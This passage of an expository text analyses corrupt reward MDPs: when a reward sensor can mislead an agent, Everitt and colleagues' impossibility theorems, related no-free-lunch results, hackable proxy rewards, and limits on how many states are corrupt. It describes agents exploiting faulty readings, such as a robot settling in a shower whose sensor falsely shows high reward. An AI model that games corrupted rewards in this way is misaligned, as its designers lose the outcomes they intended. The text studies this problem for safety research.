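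The average-case form depends entirely on the equal weights. With the earlier odds of nine to one in favour of μ, always baking has an expected reward of 7 and always showering has 1. So the average-case result does not apply to a designer with good reason to trust the sensor. (Theorems about averages of this sort are the older tradition, going back to Wolpert and Macready's work on optimisation.)

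### A test for any restricted class

Most designers can rule out some members of the full class. They can check whether their knowledge is enough by grouping the remaining members by observational equivalence. Two CRMDPs are observationally equivalent if they have the same transitions and the same observed rewards in every state the agent can reach.

A policy behaves the same way in every member of a group. If no single behaviour is nearly optimal in all of them, every policy loses a fixed amount per step in at least one member, however long it runs. A class is therefore learnable only if each group has one behaviour whose regret per step goes to zero in every member.

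The two houses in the first example fail the test, because the kitchen is best in one and the shower in the other. If the shower in the second house were worth 0.25 instead of 1, the sensor would still show 1 there in both houses, but the kitchen, at 0.5, would be best in both. The class would then be learnable, even though the robot would never find out the shower's true reward.

The condition is also sufficient if the class is finite and has no traps, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. An agent can then proceed as follows:

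1. Explore. One visit to a state reveals its observed reward, since the corruption function is fixed. The transitions may be random, but only finitely many transition functions are possible. If any two of them differ somewhere by at least δ in probability, then trying each action in each state on the order of (log t)/δ² times identifies the right one, with a chance of error of at most 1/t.
2. Look up the group that matches these transitions and readings.
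3. Return to the starting state and follow the behaviour that is nearly optimal throughout that group.

Exploring and returning take a number of steps proportional to log t. A wrong identification can add as much as t to the regret, but its probability is at most 1/t, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret. Divided by t, the regret from each of these sources and from the chosen behaviour goes to zero as t grows. Everitt and colleagues use a similar explore-then-exploit argument for agents that can observe the rewards of states they are not in. Their agent must first learn the whole true reward function, while the agent here only needs to identify its group.

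The same procedure gives the size of the loss when a class fails. In each group, the agent follows the behaviour with the smallest worst-case regret. In the long run, the class's unavoidable loss per step equals that of its worst group.

The argument can fail when the environment has traps. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room worth 1 and the other to a room worth 0, the doors lock behind the robot, and the sensor is accurate. The two possible houses give different readings, so each is in its own group and the class passes the test. But the robot learns which house it is in only after a door has locked behind it, so no policy can guarantee an expected loss below 0.5 per step. The argument can also fail for infinite classes, because telling two groups apart may take longer than any number of steps fixed in advance.

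### Missing experiments and missing information

An agent may have failed to tell two environments apart because no action can distinguish them, or because it has not yet tried one that would. Murjani and Patel (2026) separate these cases in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. They call two models *globally* equivalent if they give every possible history the same probability, and equivalent *relative to a policy* if this holds for every history that the policy can produce. If two models are equivalent relative to a policy, data collected under that policy never changes the odds between them. Murjani and Patel also proved this result in the proof checker Lean.

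Visiting every state doesn't guarantee informative data. One example is a maze with two actions. Running down the corridor reveals a cue that the first model stores and the second doesn't, while waiting produces a coin toss in both. A policy that always waits visits every state of the first model but yields no information.

Murjani and Patel also give a procedure that decides whether two fully specified models are equivalent relative to a policy and, if they are not, identifies an action that would distinguish them. Its results matched a brute-force comparison of histories on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. For the learnability test, the procedure could be applied to two CRMDPs with every action allowed. If it found no distinguishing action, no experiment could tell the agent which of the two it was in.

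But a lack of information does not always cause regret. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) studies problems without states in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives feedback that may differ from the reward. In one example, the feedback is always the same symbol, the first action always gives a reward of 1, and the second always gives 0. A good algorithm therefore has no regret even though it never learns anything. If the set of possible parameters is widened so that the first action's reward may be negative, the second action is sometimes better, and every learner has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases.

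The rates for this family of problems are known, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes three of them.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over t steps must grow at least as fast as √t if the agent can compare the candidate best actions by playing only actions that are at least as good. It must grow at least as fast as t^(2/3) if the comparison requires worse actions, and as fast as t if no actions allow the comparison. The regret per step tends to zero in the first two cases but not in the third.

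### Rewards that are hidden instead of false

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use nearly the same test for problems in which the agent sometimes receives no reward reading. They call such a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal for all reward functions that the agent cannot distinguish, and unsolvable otherwise. They call it hopeless if every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function, as when the agent never observes any reward.

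They also report near-optimal behaviour in problems that are formally unsolvable. Their agents, such as a simulated plant-watering robot, used a neural network to predict unseen rewards from the ones they had seen. This is consistent with the test because the network in effect assumes that similar situations have similar rewards, which rules out some members of the class. Where this assumption was wrong, the agents extrapolated wrongly and behaved badly.

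Proving that an algorithm converges also doesn't prove that its regret vanishes. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that their algorithm converges to a "minimax-optimal" policy even if some rewards are never observable. This is the policy with the best worst-case *return*, which treats every reward that stays hidden as the lowest possible one. In their example, an agent can go up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but it never sees the outcome of going left. Their algorithm learns to go up.

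If the snake is worth 0, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1, this example has the same structure as the kitchen and the shower. Always going up guarantees 0.5 per step, but it has twice the worst-case regret of dividing the time equally between up and left. Neither policy is wrong, because the first maximizes worst-case return and the second minimizes worst-case regret. A designer who fears the snake more than a missed treasure may well prefer the first. When all corruption is allowed, however, maximizing worst-case return doesn't help the designer choose, because every policy earns 0 in the environment where every state is worth 0.

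Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor either reveals the true reward or hides it. They exclude, for example, a monitor that always returns 0 as a pathological case. Their guarantee therefore does not apply to an agent whose sensor may show a false reward.

### Putting a number on uninformative feedback

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much a lack of information costs for a given purpose. Their starting point is a *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that fits the available feedback. A purpose consists of a set of things one might choose and a loss L(r, x) for choosing x when r is the true reward function. The *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that purpose is

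min_x max_{r in the feasible set} L(r, x)

or the smallest loss that one can guarantee. If the purpose is to choose a policy, the loss is its regret. For a group of observationally equivalent CRMDPs, the feasible set consists of the true reward functions in the group, and the uninformativeness is exactly the group's unavoidable loss. With ten freely accessible rooms and all corruption allowed, it comes to 0.9 per step.

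An earlier paper, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), uses the same quantity to choose policies. It describes this as a game in which an adversary responds to each policy by picking the reward function that maximises that policy's regret. In the ten-room example, the adversary would put all the reward in the room that the policy visits least.

Under Lazzati and Metelli's definition, the same feedback can be useless for one purpose and sufficient for another. In the house where the kitchen is worth 0.5 and the shower either 0 or 0.25, the uninformativeness for choosing a policy is zero, since the kitchen is best either way. For estimating the shower's value, it is 0.125, the error of a guess halfway between the two values.

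Measuring the loss is also more useful than a yes-or-no test when a class narrowly fails the test. Lazzati and Metelli contrast their measure with a test by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which a class passes only if all feasible reward functions lead to the same choice. In their example, three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one reward function, and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under another. The best action differs between the two, so the class fails the test even if Δ is tiny. But always taking the first action loses at most Δ.

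Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be better still; that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward function. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and loses Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, it takes the first action about 91 per cent of the time and loses about 0.09.

The measure also reveals a weakness in a common way of using feedback, which is to pick any reward function that fits and find an optimal policy for it. Suppose the household knows only that baking is optimal. A robot that always bakes then has no regret. But a reward function that gives every room the same value also fits, and a robot that optimises it may end up in the shower, where its loss could be as large as possible. The best policy's loss is zero while the worst policy's is maximal, so the factor of one half from Theorem 11 does not hold here. It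 fails because the household's knowledge rules out the reversed environments.

In a small experiment, Lazzati and Metelli estimated how strongly a simulated person, Alice, preferred one way of driving along a road to another. The true difference in value was 0.39. They gave their algorithm six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's tastes: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual drives. The differences that fitted this feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary pick from that range could have been off by 1.64. When the quantity being estimated is a single number, choosing the midpoint always halves the worst-case error in this way. Since the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough to determine which way of driving Alice preferred.

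## Comparing the theorem with other no-free-lunch theorems

Everitt and colleagues introduce Theorem 11 as similar to the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, and it leads to much the same conclusion, that no method is guaranteed to do well without assumptions about the problem. But several results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and the difficulties they describe have different remedies. More data overcomes some of these difficulties but doesn't help with others. A preference for simple explanations helps with those in the older theorems but not much with corrupt reward.

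### Searching for the best option

The best-known of these theorems is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of points and an unknown function f that gives each point one of finitely many values. A search algorithm looks at one new point at a time and may use everything it has seen so far to choose the next. They prove that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of looks m and any sequence of values d,

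Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over all possible functions. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of seeing the sequence d. It also has the same average score on any measure that depends only on the values seen.

Suppose each of three rooms either holds a prize (1) or does not (0), and a robot may open two of them. A simple robot opens the left room and then the middle one. An adaptive robot opens the middle room first, then the left room if it found a prize and the right room if it did not.

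| Prizes (left, middle, right) | Simple robot sees | Calculating robot sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible sequences appears twice in each column. Each robot finds at least one prize in six of the eight houses, so the calculating robot gains nothing on average from its rule. Wolpert and Macready point out that, for the same reason, hill climbing is no better on average at finding a maximum than hill descending or random search.

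The averages can be equal over a smaller set of functions too. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that this happens exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*: shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives another function in the set. The three houses with exactly one prize form such a set, and each robot finds the prize in two of them. If the prize is known not to be in the right-hand room, only two houses remain and the set is no longer closed. The simple robot then always finds the prize, while the calculating one finds it half the time. (If the functions have unequal probabilities, the condition is that shuffling leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

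Two strategies with the same average regret can have different worst-case regrets. Suppose there are only two rooms, the robot may open one, and its regret is the best available prize minus the one it finds. A robot that always opens the left room has a regret of 1 if only the right room holds a prize, and 0 in the other three houses. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 in each of the two houses with a single prize, and 0 in the other two. Both average 0.25 over the four houses, but their worst-case regrets are 1 and 0.5. Wolpert and Macready likewise found that two algorithms with equal averages can differ when compared function by function. Theorem 11 therefore does not follow from their theorem. Their result is closest to the average-case form for CRMDPs, which gives each environment and its reverse equal weight.

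The more important difference is that in search, opening a room reveals its true value, so a robot that may open every room is sure to find the best one. If the values are shuffled between rooms, the robot can detect the change by opening the rooms affected. The reversal in Theorem 11 leaves all readings unchanged, so the robot can't detect it even by opening every room.

### Predicting unseen cases

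Wolpert proved a companion result for prediction in 1996. The unknown is now a target function that gives every item a label, say 0 or 1. A learner sees the correct labels of some items, the training set, and must predict the rest. If all targets are equally likely, every learner has the same average error outside the training set, which is one half when there are two labels. This follows from a pairing much like the one in Theorem 11. Each target has a partner that agrees with it on the training set and gives every other item the opposite label, so any prediction outside the training set is right for exactly one of the two.

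Textbooks usually give a worst-case version, which has a short proof:

1. Take 2m items. Pick one at random m times, allowing repeats, and show the learner its correct label each time.
2. At least m items, or half of the total, remain unseen.
3. Average over all 2^(2m) targets. Any prediction for an unseen item is right for half of the targets, so the average error over all items is at least ½ × ½ = ¼.
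4. For at least one target, the learner does no better than this average. Its expected error there is at least ¼, even though a perfect predictor exists.

Since the error cannot exceed 1, the learner also has at least a one in seven chance of an error of ⅛ or more for that target. Textbooks often state the result in this form.

This theorem's conclusion no longer holds once the learner has enough data. With 1,000 items, about 37 per cent are still unseen after 1,000 random picks, but only about 0.005 per cent after 10,000. Knowledge about the target can have the same effect. If the items lie in a row and the learner knows that their labels switch from 0 to 1 at only one place, it can locate the switch with ten well-chosen examples.

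In both the search theorem and the prediction theorem, the learner's data are correct but incomplete. If the items are the states of a CRMDP and the labels are observed rewards, a learner that has visited every state can predict every label without error. But it has learned the observed reward function R̂, and the bound on its regret in terms of the true reward function Ṙ is as high as before.

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), distinguishes limits of *induction* from limits of *indistinguishability*. In the first, several explanations fit the experience so far, but a learner could find the right one in the long run. In the second, the process that produced the data has destroyed the information, so no amount of data can recover it. The survey puts the search and prediction theorems under induction and the problem of inferring preferences under indistinguishability.

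They also classify reward corruption as an induction problem, apparently because the proof uses a no-free-lunch argument. This looks like a mistake by their own definitions, since an environment and its reverse give identical readings forever. The classification matters in practice because it suggests that longer training would help.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Theorem 11 most closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result on inferring what a person wants. A planner p with reward R produces the same behaviour as the reversed planner −p with reward −R, so behaviour alone does not determine the person's goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every state, so more observations would not help.

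If a person's biases are unknown, watching more of their behaviour need not reveal their preferences. Two other kinds of ambiguity are milder. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Watching a person in a single environment may not reveal all of their preferences, but watching them in more environments can.

The reversed pair is one of many planner-reward pairs that fit the same behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. The equivalent in a CRMDP is a sensor whose reading in each state is fixed regardless of the true reward, though the reading may differ between states.

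Preferring simple explanations does not remove these rivals. Beyond the tie between a pair and its reverse, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd rivals are probably simpler than the truth. Any pair that reproduces a behaviour must contain enough information to compute it, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Three pairs come close to this minimum:

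- a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the greedy planner's reward

If the greedy pair is right, the person never makes a mistake. If the anti-greedy pair is right, the person never does anything else.

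A realistic account of a person probably needs a longer program. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a realistic account includes details that the behaviour does not determine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours accounts that nobody would accept.

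One paper describes the possible regret as near-maximal, although the inequality it takes from Everitt and colleagues guarantees only half of the maximum. If the agent can choose freely among n states, the unavoidable loss is 1 − 1/n per step, so the stronger wording is justified when n is large.

The normative assumption that people are more often right than wrong about how to get what they want would help by ruling out most reversed planners. Knowing that a sensor is not reversed helps in the same way in a CRMDP.

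### Proxy rewards that never conflict with the true reward

A designer who already has a proxy reward may want to know whether increasing it could ever lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and cleaning each is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom never conflicts with the true reward, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

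Such safe proxies are rare. Suppose the agent may use any stationary policy, meaning one that chooses actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Two rewards then avoid all conflict only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them rates all policies equally. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not help.

The cause is that expected reward is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If policies may also depend on the past, the proof is short. Take two rewards that never conflict, neither of which ranks all policies equally:

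1. Some policy is best by both rewards, and some policy is worst by both. Otherwise, a best policy for one reward and a best policy for the other would be in conflict, and likewise for the worst.
2. Toss a weighted coin at the start, follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
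3. Any other policy π therefore earns the same as the mixture with some λ = α by the first reward, and the same as the mixture with some λ = β by the second.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π by one reward and worse by the other, which is a conflict. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

This proof involves no learner and takes both rewards as given, and the theorem does not measure any loss, so it addresses a different question from Theorem 11. In the earlier house example, the kitchen is the best room whether the shower is worth 0 or 0.25. Observed and true reward conflict because the shower sensor is stuck at 1, but the class is learnable. Hackability is a reason not to maximise the observed reward, and Theorem 11 gives conditions under which using it in some other way does not help either.

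A second theorem in the same paper gives a more positive result for finite sets of policies. It states that for every reward there is another reward that never conflicts with it and does not rank all policies equally, but still ranks them somewhat differently. The original version required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by a different group, showed that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line.

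A set of two policies, always baking and always showering, shows why. A reward can favour baking, favour showering or rank them equally. Two rewards that each have a preference therefore either agree or have opposite preferences, which means they conflict. The original proof changes a reward gradually until it is about to reverse one preference, and stops where the two policies tie. If all visit counts lie on one line, a tie between two of them is a tie between all of them. Adding a policy whose visit counts are off the line, such as always cleaning, removes the problem. For example, a reward that ranks baking above cleaning and cleaning above showering never conflicts with one that ranks baking and cleaning equally and showering below both. The correction is minor, as the 2026 paper itself says.

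The same paper extends the idea to errors in an agent's model of how its actions change the state. On the policy sets covered by the first theorem, two such models must also conflict about some pair of policies, unless they rank all policies identically or one ranks them all equally. The paper finds no guarantee for finite sets like the one for rewards, but it does limit how large a conflict can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two models' next-state probabilities are never more than δ apart in total variation distance. Then the models cannot have opposite preferences that both exceed ε in total reward, provided that the agent's effective horizon (roughly, how many future steps count) is at most

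H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. This is the relevant result when the transitions, rather than the reward, are in doubt.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) uses "no free lunch" for a limit on efficiency. In his model, N agents, some of them people, have to agree about M objectives, each of which depends on which of D states the world is in. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

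Nayebi proves that in the hardest cases any way of communicating takes at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Unlimited computing power does not lower it. But he also proves that rational agents always reach agreement, after at most on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The lower bound therefore sets a minimum amount of communication but does not rule out agreement, and agreeing on fewer objectives reduces that minimum.

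Agents with limited computing power can need an enormous amount of computation to reach agreement. For two such agents and one objective, Nayebi calculates about 10 to the power of 10^13.28 basic operations, even with loose tolerances. This figure comes from an upper bound on his procedure, so agreement might be possible with fewer operations. A separate lower bound applies to agents that learn by sampling. If two of them disagree only because of one rare state, whose probability shrinks like e^(−D), finding that state takes on the order of e^D samples, or about 485 million for D = 20.

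Nayebi concludes from such rare states that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large problems. He recommends concentrating checks on the states where errors would do the most harm. This makes sense for his model, in which an agent has limited computing power but can evaluate the objective correctly in any state it considers, an ability that an agent in a CRMDP lacks.

### The objection from priors and simplicity

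The standard objection to no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution. In practice, neighbouring points tend to have similar values, and functions with short descriptions seem to turn up more often than patternless ones. A typical function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of 300 bits takes about 2^300 bits to write down, which no computer could store. An average over all functions therefore mostly covers functions that nobody will encounter. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the usual way around these theorems is a prior favouring simplicity, and cite a 2014 paper by Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter on a free lunch for optimisation under such a prior.

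The objection is correct about search. Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it faces. Suppose the left and middle rooms in the earlier example each hold a prize with probability 0.5, and the right room holds one with probability 0.1. The simple robot then finds a prize 75 per cent of the time and the calculating robot 55 per cent.

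Defenders of the theorems have several replies. One is that the objection supports their point, because the advantage comes entirely from knowing which room is poor. The theorem applies again when a designer knows only that one of the three rooms is poor and considers each equally likely to be that room. Both robots then find a prize about 62 per cent of the time.

Wolpert and Macready also reply to the objection that a designer faces one definite problem, not a random one. They argue that even a fully specified function has unknown features, such as where its maximum is. Practitioners also use the same algorithm on a whole class of problems, which amounts to treating the differences within the class as unknown.

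A given search method can also fail on simple functions. One can build such a function by starting with one that the method handles well and hiding a higher value at a point it is unlikely to visit early on. If the points are strings of 300 bits, describing the new function takes only about 300 extra bits for the location, plus a few for the value. A simplicity prior that halves a function's probability with each extra bit gives each of these functions about 2^(−300) of the original's weight. But there are nearly 2^300 of them, so their combined weight can be a substantial fraction of the original's. This argument does not show that all search methods perform equally well on average under such a prior, but it does show that simplicity alone is a weak guarantee of good performance.

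For corrupt reward, the complaint about uniform distributions affects only the average-case form of the theorem. Theorem 11 is a worst-case result and involves no distribution, so an objector has to claim that the bad environments are impossible, or so unlikely that expected regret is the better measure.

Worst-case results are also harder to break by removing a few cases than average-case results are. The eight three-room houses form 255 non-empty classes, of which only 15 are closed under permutation, so most classes don't give equal averages. In a CRMDP, one pair of environments with the same readings and conflicting best policies is enough to force a loss, and adding environments to the class can never reduce the worst-case regret.

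The argument from unstorable functions does not apply to corrupt reward MDPs, because the troublesome environments can be very simple, such as one where the sensor is reversed everywhere.

A preference for simplicity does have some effect, but often not the desired one. Imagine a house with 1,024 rooms. The sensor shows 0.5 in every room where there is work to do and 0 in every other room, except that it shows 1 in the shower, where there is no work. Two explanations suggest themselves:

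- The true reward follows the rule except in the shower, which is worth 1, and the sensor is honest everywhere.
- The true reward follows the rule everywhere, and the sensor is honest except in the shower, where it shows 1.

Both explanations of the shower reading need the rule, ten bits to pick out the shower among the rooms, and the value 1, so they are about equally simple. Yet the best policy is to stay in the shower if the reward there really is 1, and to work if the sensor is faulty. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore identifies the reading as an exception but doesn't determine whether the exception is in the reward or in the sensor. If the readings contain no such exception, the simplest explanation is usually that the sensor is accurate, which is wrong whenever a fault happens to fit the pattern.

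In search and prediction, two people who start with different priors come to agree as they see more values, provided that neither has ruled out the truth. In a corrupt reward MDP, readings never change the odds between an environment and its reverse, so two designers who disagree about whether a sensor is reversed will go on disagreeing, and may always prefer different policies.

A prior based on outside knowledge of the sensor can still be reasonable. Such a prior is an assumption about the signal, expressed as a probability, and stating it lets other people check it. Everitt and colleagues similarly take their theorem as a reason to specify how the observed reward relates to the true one.

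### Choosing between the theorems

A designer can usually tell which theorem fits a problem by asking what is unknown.

| Problem | What is unknown | Type of claim | What drives it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt reward | The true rewards behind the readings | Worst case | Reversing the true rewards while keeping every reading | Facts about the reward or the sensor that rule out conflicting explanations |
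| Search | Values of unvisited points | Average | Shuffling values among points | A prior that favours some arrangements, or visiting every point |
| Prediction | Labels outside the training set | Average (1996) or worst case (textbooks) | Flipping the unseen labels | More data, or limits on the possible targets |
| Inferring goals | How behaviour divides into goals and biases | Worst case | Negating both planner and reward | Assumptions about goals or biases |
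| Proxy rewards | Nothing, since both rewards are given | Existence of a conflict | Linearity of expected reward in visit counts | A finite set of policies whose visit counts are not all on one line |
| Agreement | What the other agents believe | Worst-case cost | The number of objectives, agents and states | Fewer objectives or agents, or a focus on the states that matter most |

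## Limiting how many states can be corrupt

A designer who cannot guarantee that a reward sensor is accurate in every state may still be confident that it fails in only a few. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt. The agent knows q, but not which states are corrupt or what their true rewards are. Setting q = 0 rules out corruption, while setting q to the total number of states allows every state to be corrupt.

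The assumption also lets designers name some safe states, where the sensor is guaranteed to be correct. The limit q applies only to the other states, which are called *risky*. In the examples below, every state is risky.

Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of the errors instead, so that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount. They rejected this because their examples violate it. In both the shower and the boat's lagoon, the observed reward is high but the true reward is little or nothing.

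### What the limit rules out

When q is small, allowing at most q corrupt states usually rules out the reversed partner that the proof of Theorem 11 needs. If a state's observed reward is not 0.5, it is wrong in μ or in μ⁻, because it cannot equal both Ṙ(s) and 1 − Ṙ(s). If each environment has at most q corrupt states, this can happen in at most 2q states. So if more than 2q states have an observed reward other than 0.5, at least one environment in every reversed pair has more than q corrupt states.

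Many other explanations remain possible. Suppose a house has three rooms, and each room's reward can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Without a limit, 1,331 true reward functions fit any set of readings. With q = 1, at most one reading can be wrong, so 31 fit: the readings themselves, plus ten alternative values for each room.

An agent can avoid regret even when several candidate reward functions remain, if one behaviour is best for all of them. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, two states have observed rewards of 0 and 1, the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and at most one state can be corrupt (q = 1). The true rewards may then be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not (1, 0). The agent has no regret if it stays in the second state, because that state is at least as good as the first in every remaining case.

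But the same class also contains environments where both states show 0. The true rewards could then be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the agent can do no better than divide its time equally and risk a loss of 0.5 per step, which is as bad as with unlimited corruption. Similarly, if n freely accessible rooms all show 0, any one of them may be worth 1, so the unavoidable loss is 1 − 1/n per step even though only one room can be corrupt. A limit on the number of corrupt states therefore does not by itself improve the worst case for the whole class, though it helps when the readings are more informative.

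### Three rooms and one possible fault

Suppose three freely accessible rooms show 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and q = 1. The most damaging true value for a corrupt room is always 0 or 1, because the regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of that value. This leaves only a few cases to check:

| What is true | Best room | Regret of always choosing the first | Regret of mixing the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
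| All readings are correct | First | 0 | 0.05 |
| First room is worth 0 | Second | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| First room is worth 1 | First | 0 | 0.09 |
| Second room is worth 0 | First | 0 | 0.42 |
| Second room is worth 1 | Second | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Third room is worth 1 | Third | 0.1 | 0.15 |

(If the third room is worth 0, the regrets are the same as when all readings are correct.)

An agent that always chooses the first room risks a loss of 0.8 per step. To find the best mixture, let p be the share of time in the first room and 1 − p the share in the second. If the first room is worth 0, the agent earns 0.8(1 − p) when it could have earned 0.8, so it loses 0.8p. If the second is worth 0, it loses 0.9(1 − p). The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal:

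0.8p = 0.9(1 − p), so p = 0.9/1.7 ≈ 0.53

Both losses are then about 0.42.

Spending time in the third room does not help. In a weighted average of the same two losses, with weights 9/17 and 8/17, each unit of time in the first or second room adds 0.42, and each unit in the third adds 0.75. The average is therefore at least 0.42 however the agent divides its time, so the larger of the two losses is also at least 0.42.

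With q = 2, the agent does best by spending 45 per cent of its time in each of the first two rooms and 10 per cent in the third, for a worst-case loss of 0.54. With unlimited corruption, it should divide its time equally among the rooms, for a worst-case loss of 0.67. For these readings, allowing a single corrupt room raises the unavoidable loss from 0 to 0.42.

Adding good rooms would help more than improving the calculation. If ten rooms all show 0.9 and at most one is corrupt, an agent that divides its time equally among them loses at most 0.09 per step on average, while an agent that settles in one of them may lose 0.9.

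### Theorem 16: two Bayesian agents in an easy environment

A house where every room shows 0 gives the agent nothing to go on. Everitt and colleagues exclude such needle-in-a-haystack problems with three further conditions, and call an environment *easy* if it meets them:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
- Every state has an action that keeps the agent there.
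- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

The third condition ensures that there are many good states. When n risky rooms are ranked from worst to best, the k-th must be worth at least k/n. With ten rooms, the worst is worth at least 0.1, the second worst at least 0.2, and the best is worth 1. Everitt and colleagues admit that real problems seldom let an agent stay wherever it likes, but they assume it can, partly because a negative result is stronger if it holds even with this help.

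They then examine two agents. Each starts with a prior that gives every environment in the class a positive probability, and updates it as it observes states and rewards. The *RL agent* chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward of each action in each state, converges to the same behaviour in simple settings. The CR agent, described earlier, treats observed rewards as evidence and chooses the policy with the highest expected *true* reward.

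Theorem 16 states that for any number n of risky states and any q with n ≥ q > 1, there is a class of easy environments with at most q corrupt states in which both agents' worst-case regret per step tends to

1 − 1/n

In this class no state is worth less than 1/n or more than 1, so no agent could lose more. (The conference version prints 1 − 1/|S|, which also counts the safe states, but the proof gives the figure for risky states.)

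The proof builds a bad environment around whatever the agent prefers. With ten rooms, it goes as follows for the CR agent:

1. The robot can reach any room in one step. The possible rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The readings meet the third condition too, and at least one room shows 0.1.
2. The robot visits every room. The corruption function is fixed, so further visits teach it nothing new. From then on it stays in the room with the highest expected true reward, given its prior and the readings. Call this room the favourite.
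3. Now construct another environment with the same readings. The favourite is truly worth 0.1, a room that shows 0.1 is truly worth 1, and all other readings are correct. Only two rooms are corrupt.
4. This environment is still easy. Compared with the readings, two rooms have swapped values and one of them has then gone up to 1, so the k-th worst room is still worth at least k/10.
5. The robot sees the same readings, so it settles in the same favourite and earns 0.1 per step. A policy that knew the environment would earn 1. The regret is 0.9 per step, or 1 − 1/10.

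If the favourite shows 0.1, no swap is needed. If all the readings are correct, the robot loses 0.9 per step because another room is worth 1.

The argument for the RL agent is the same, except that only one room may show a reward of 1. The agent prefers that room whatever the prior.

The swap needs two corrupt rooms, so the theorem requires q > 1. However, settling in one room is not necessarily safe even when q = 1. If ten rooms all show a reward of 1, the room the agent settles in may have a true reward of only 0.1 while the other nine have a true reward of 1. This environment is also easy.

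For the CR agent, the theorem also needs a condition on the prior. In at least one environment, after the agent has seen every reading, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Otherwise the agent might be indifferent between several states and divide its time among them. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors meet this condition (the exceptions have measure zero), although some very uniform priors do not.

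### Why reasoning about corruption does not save the CR agent

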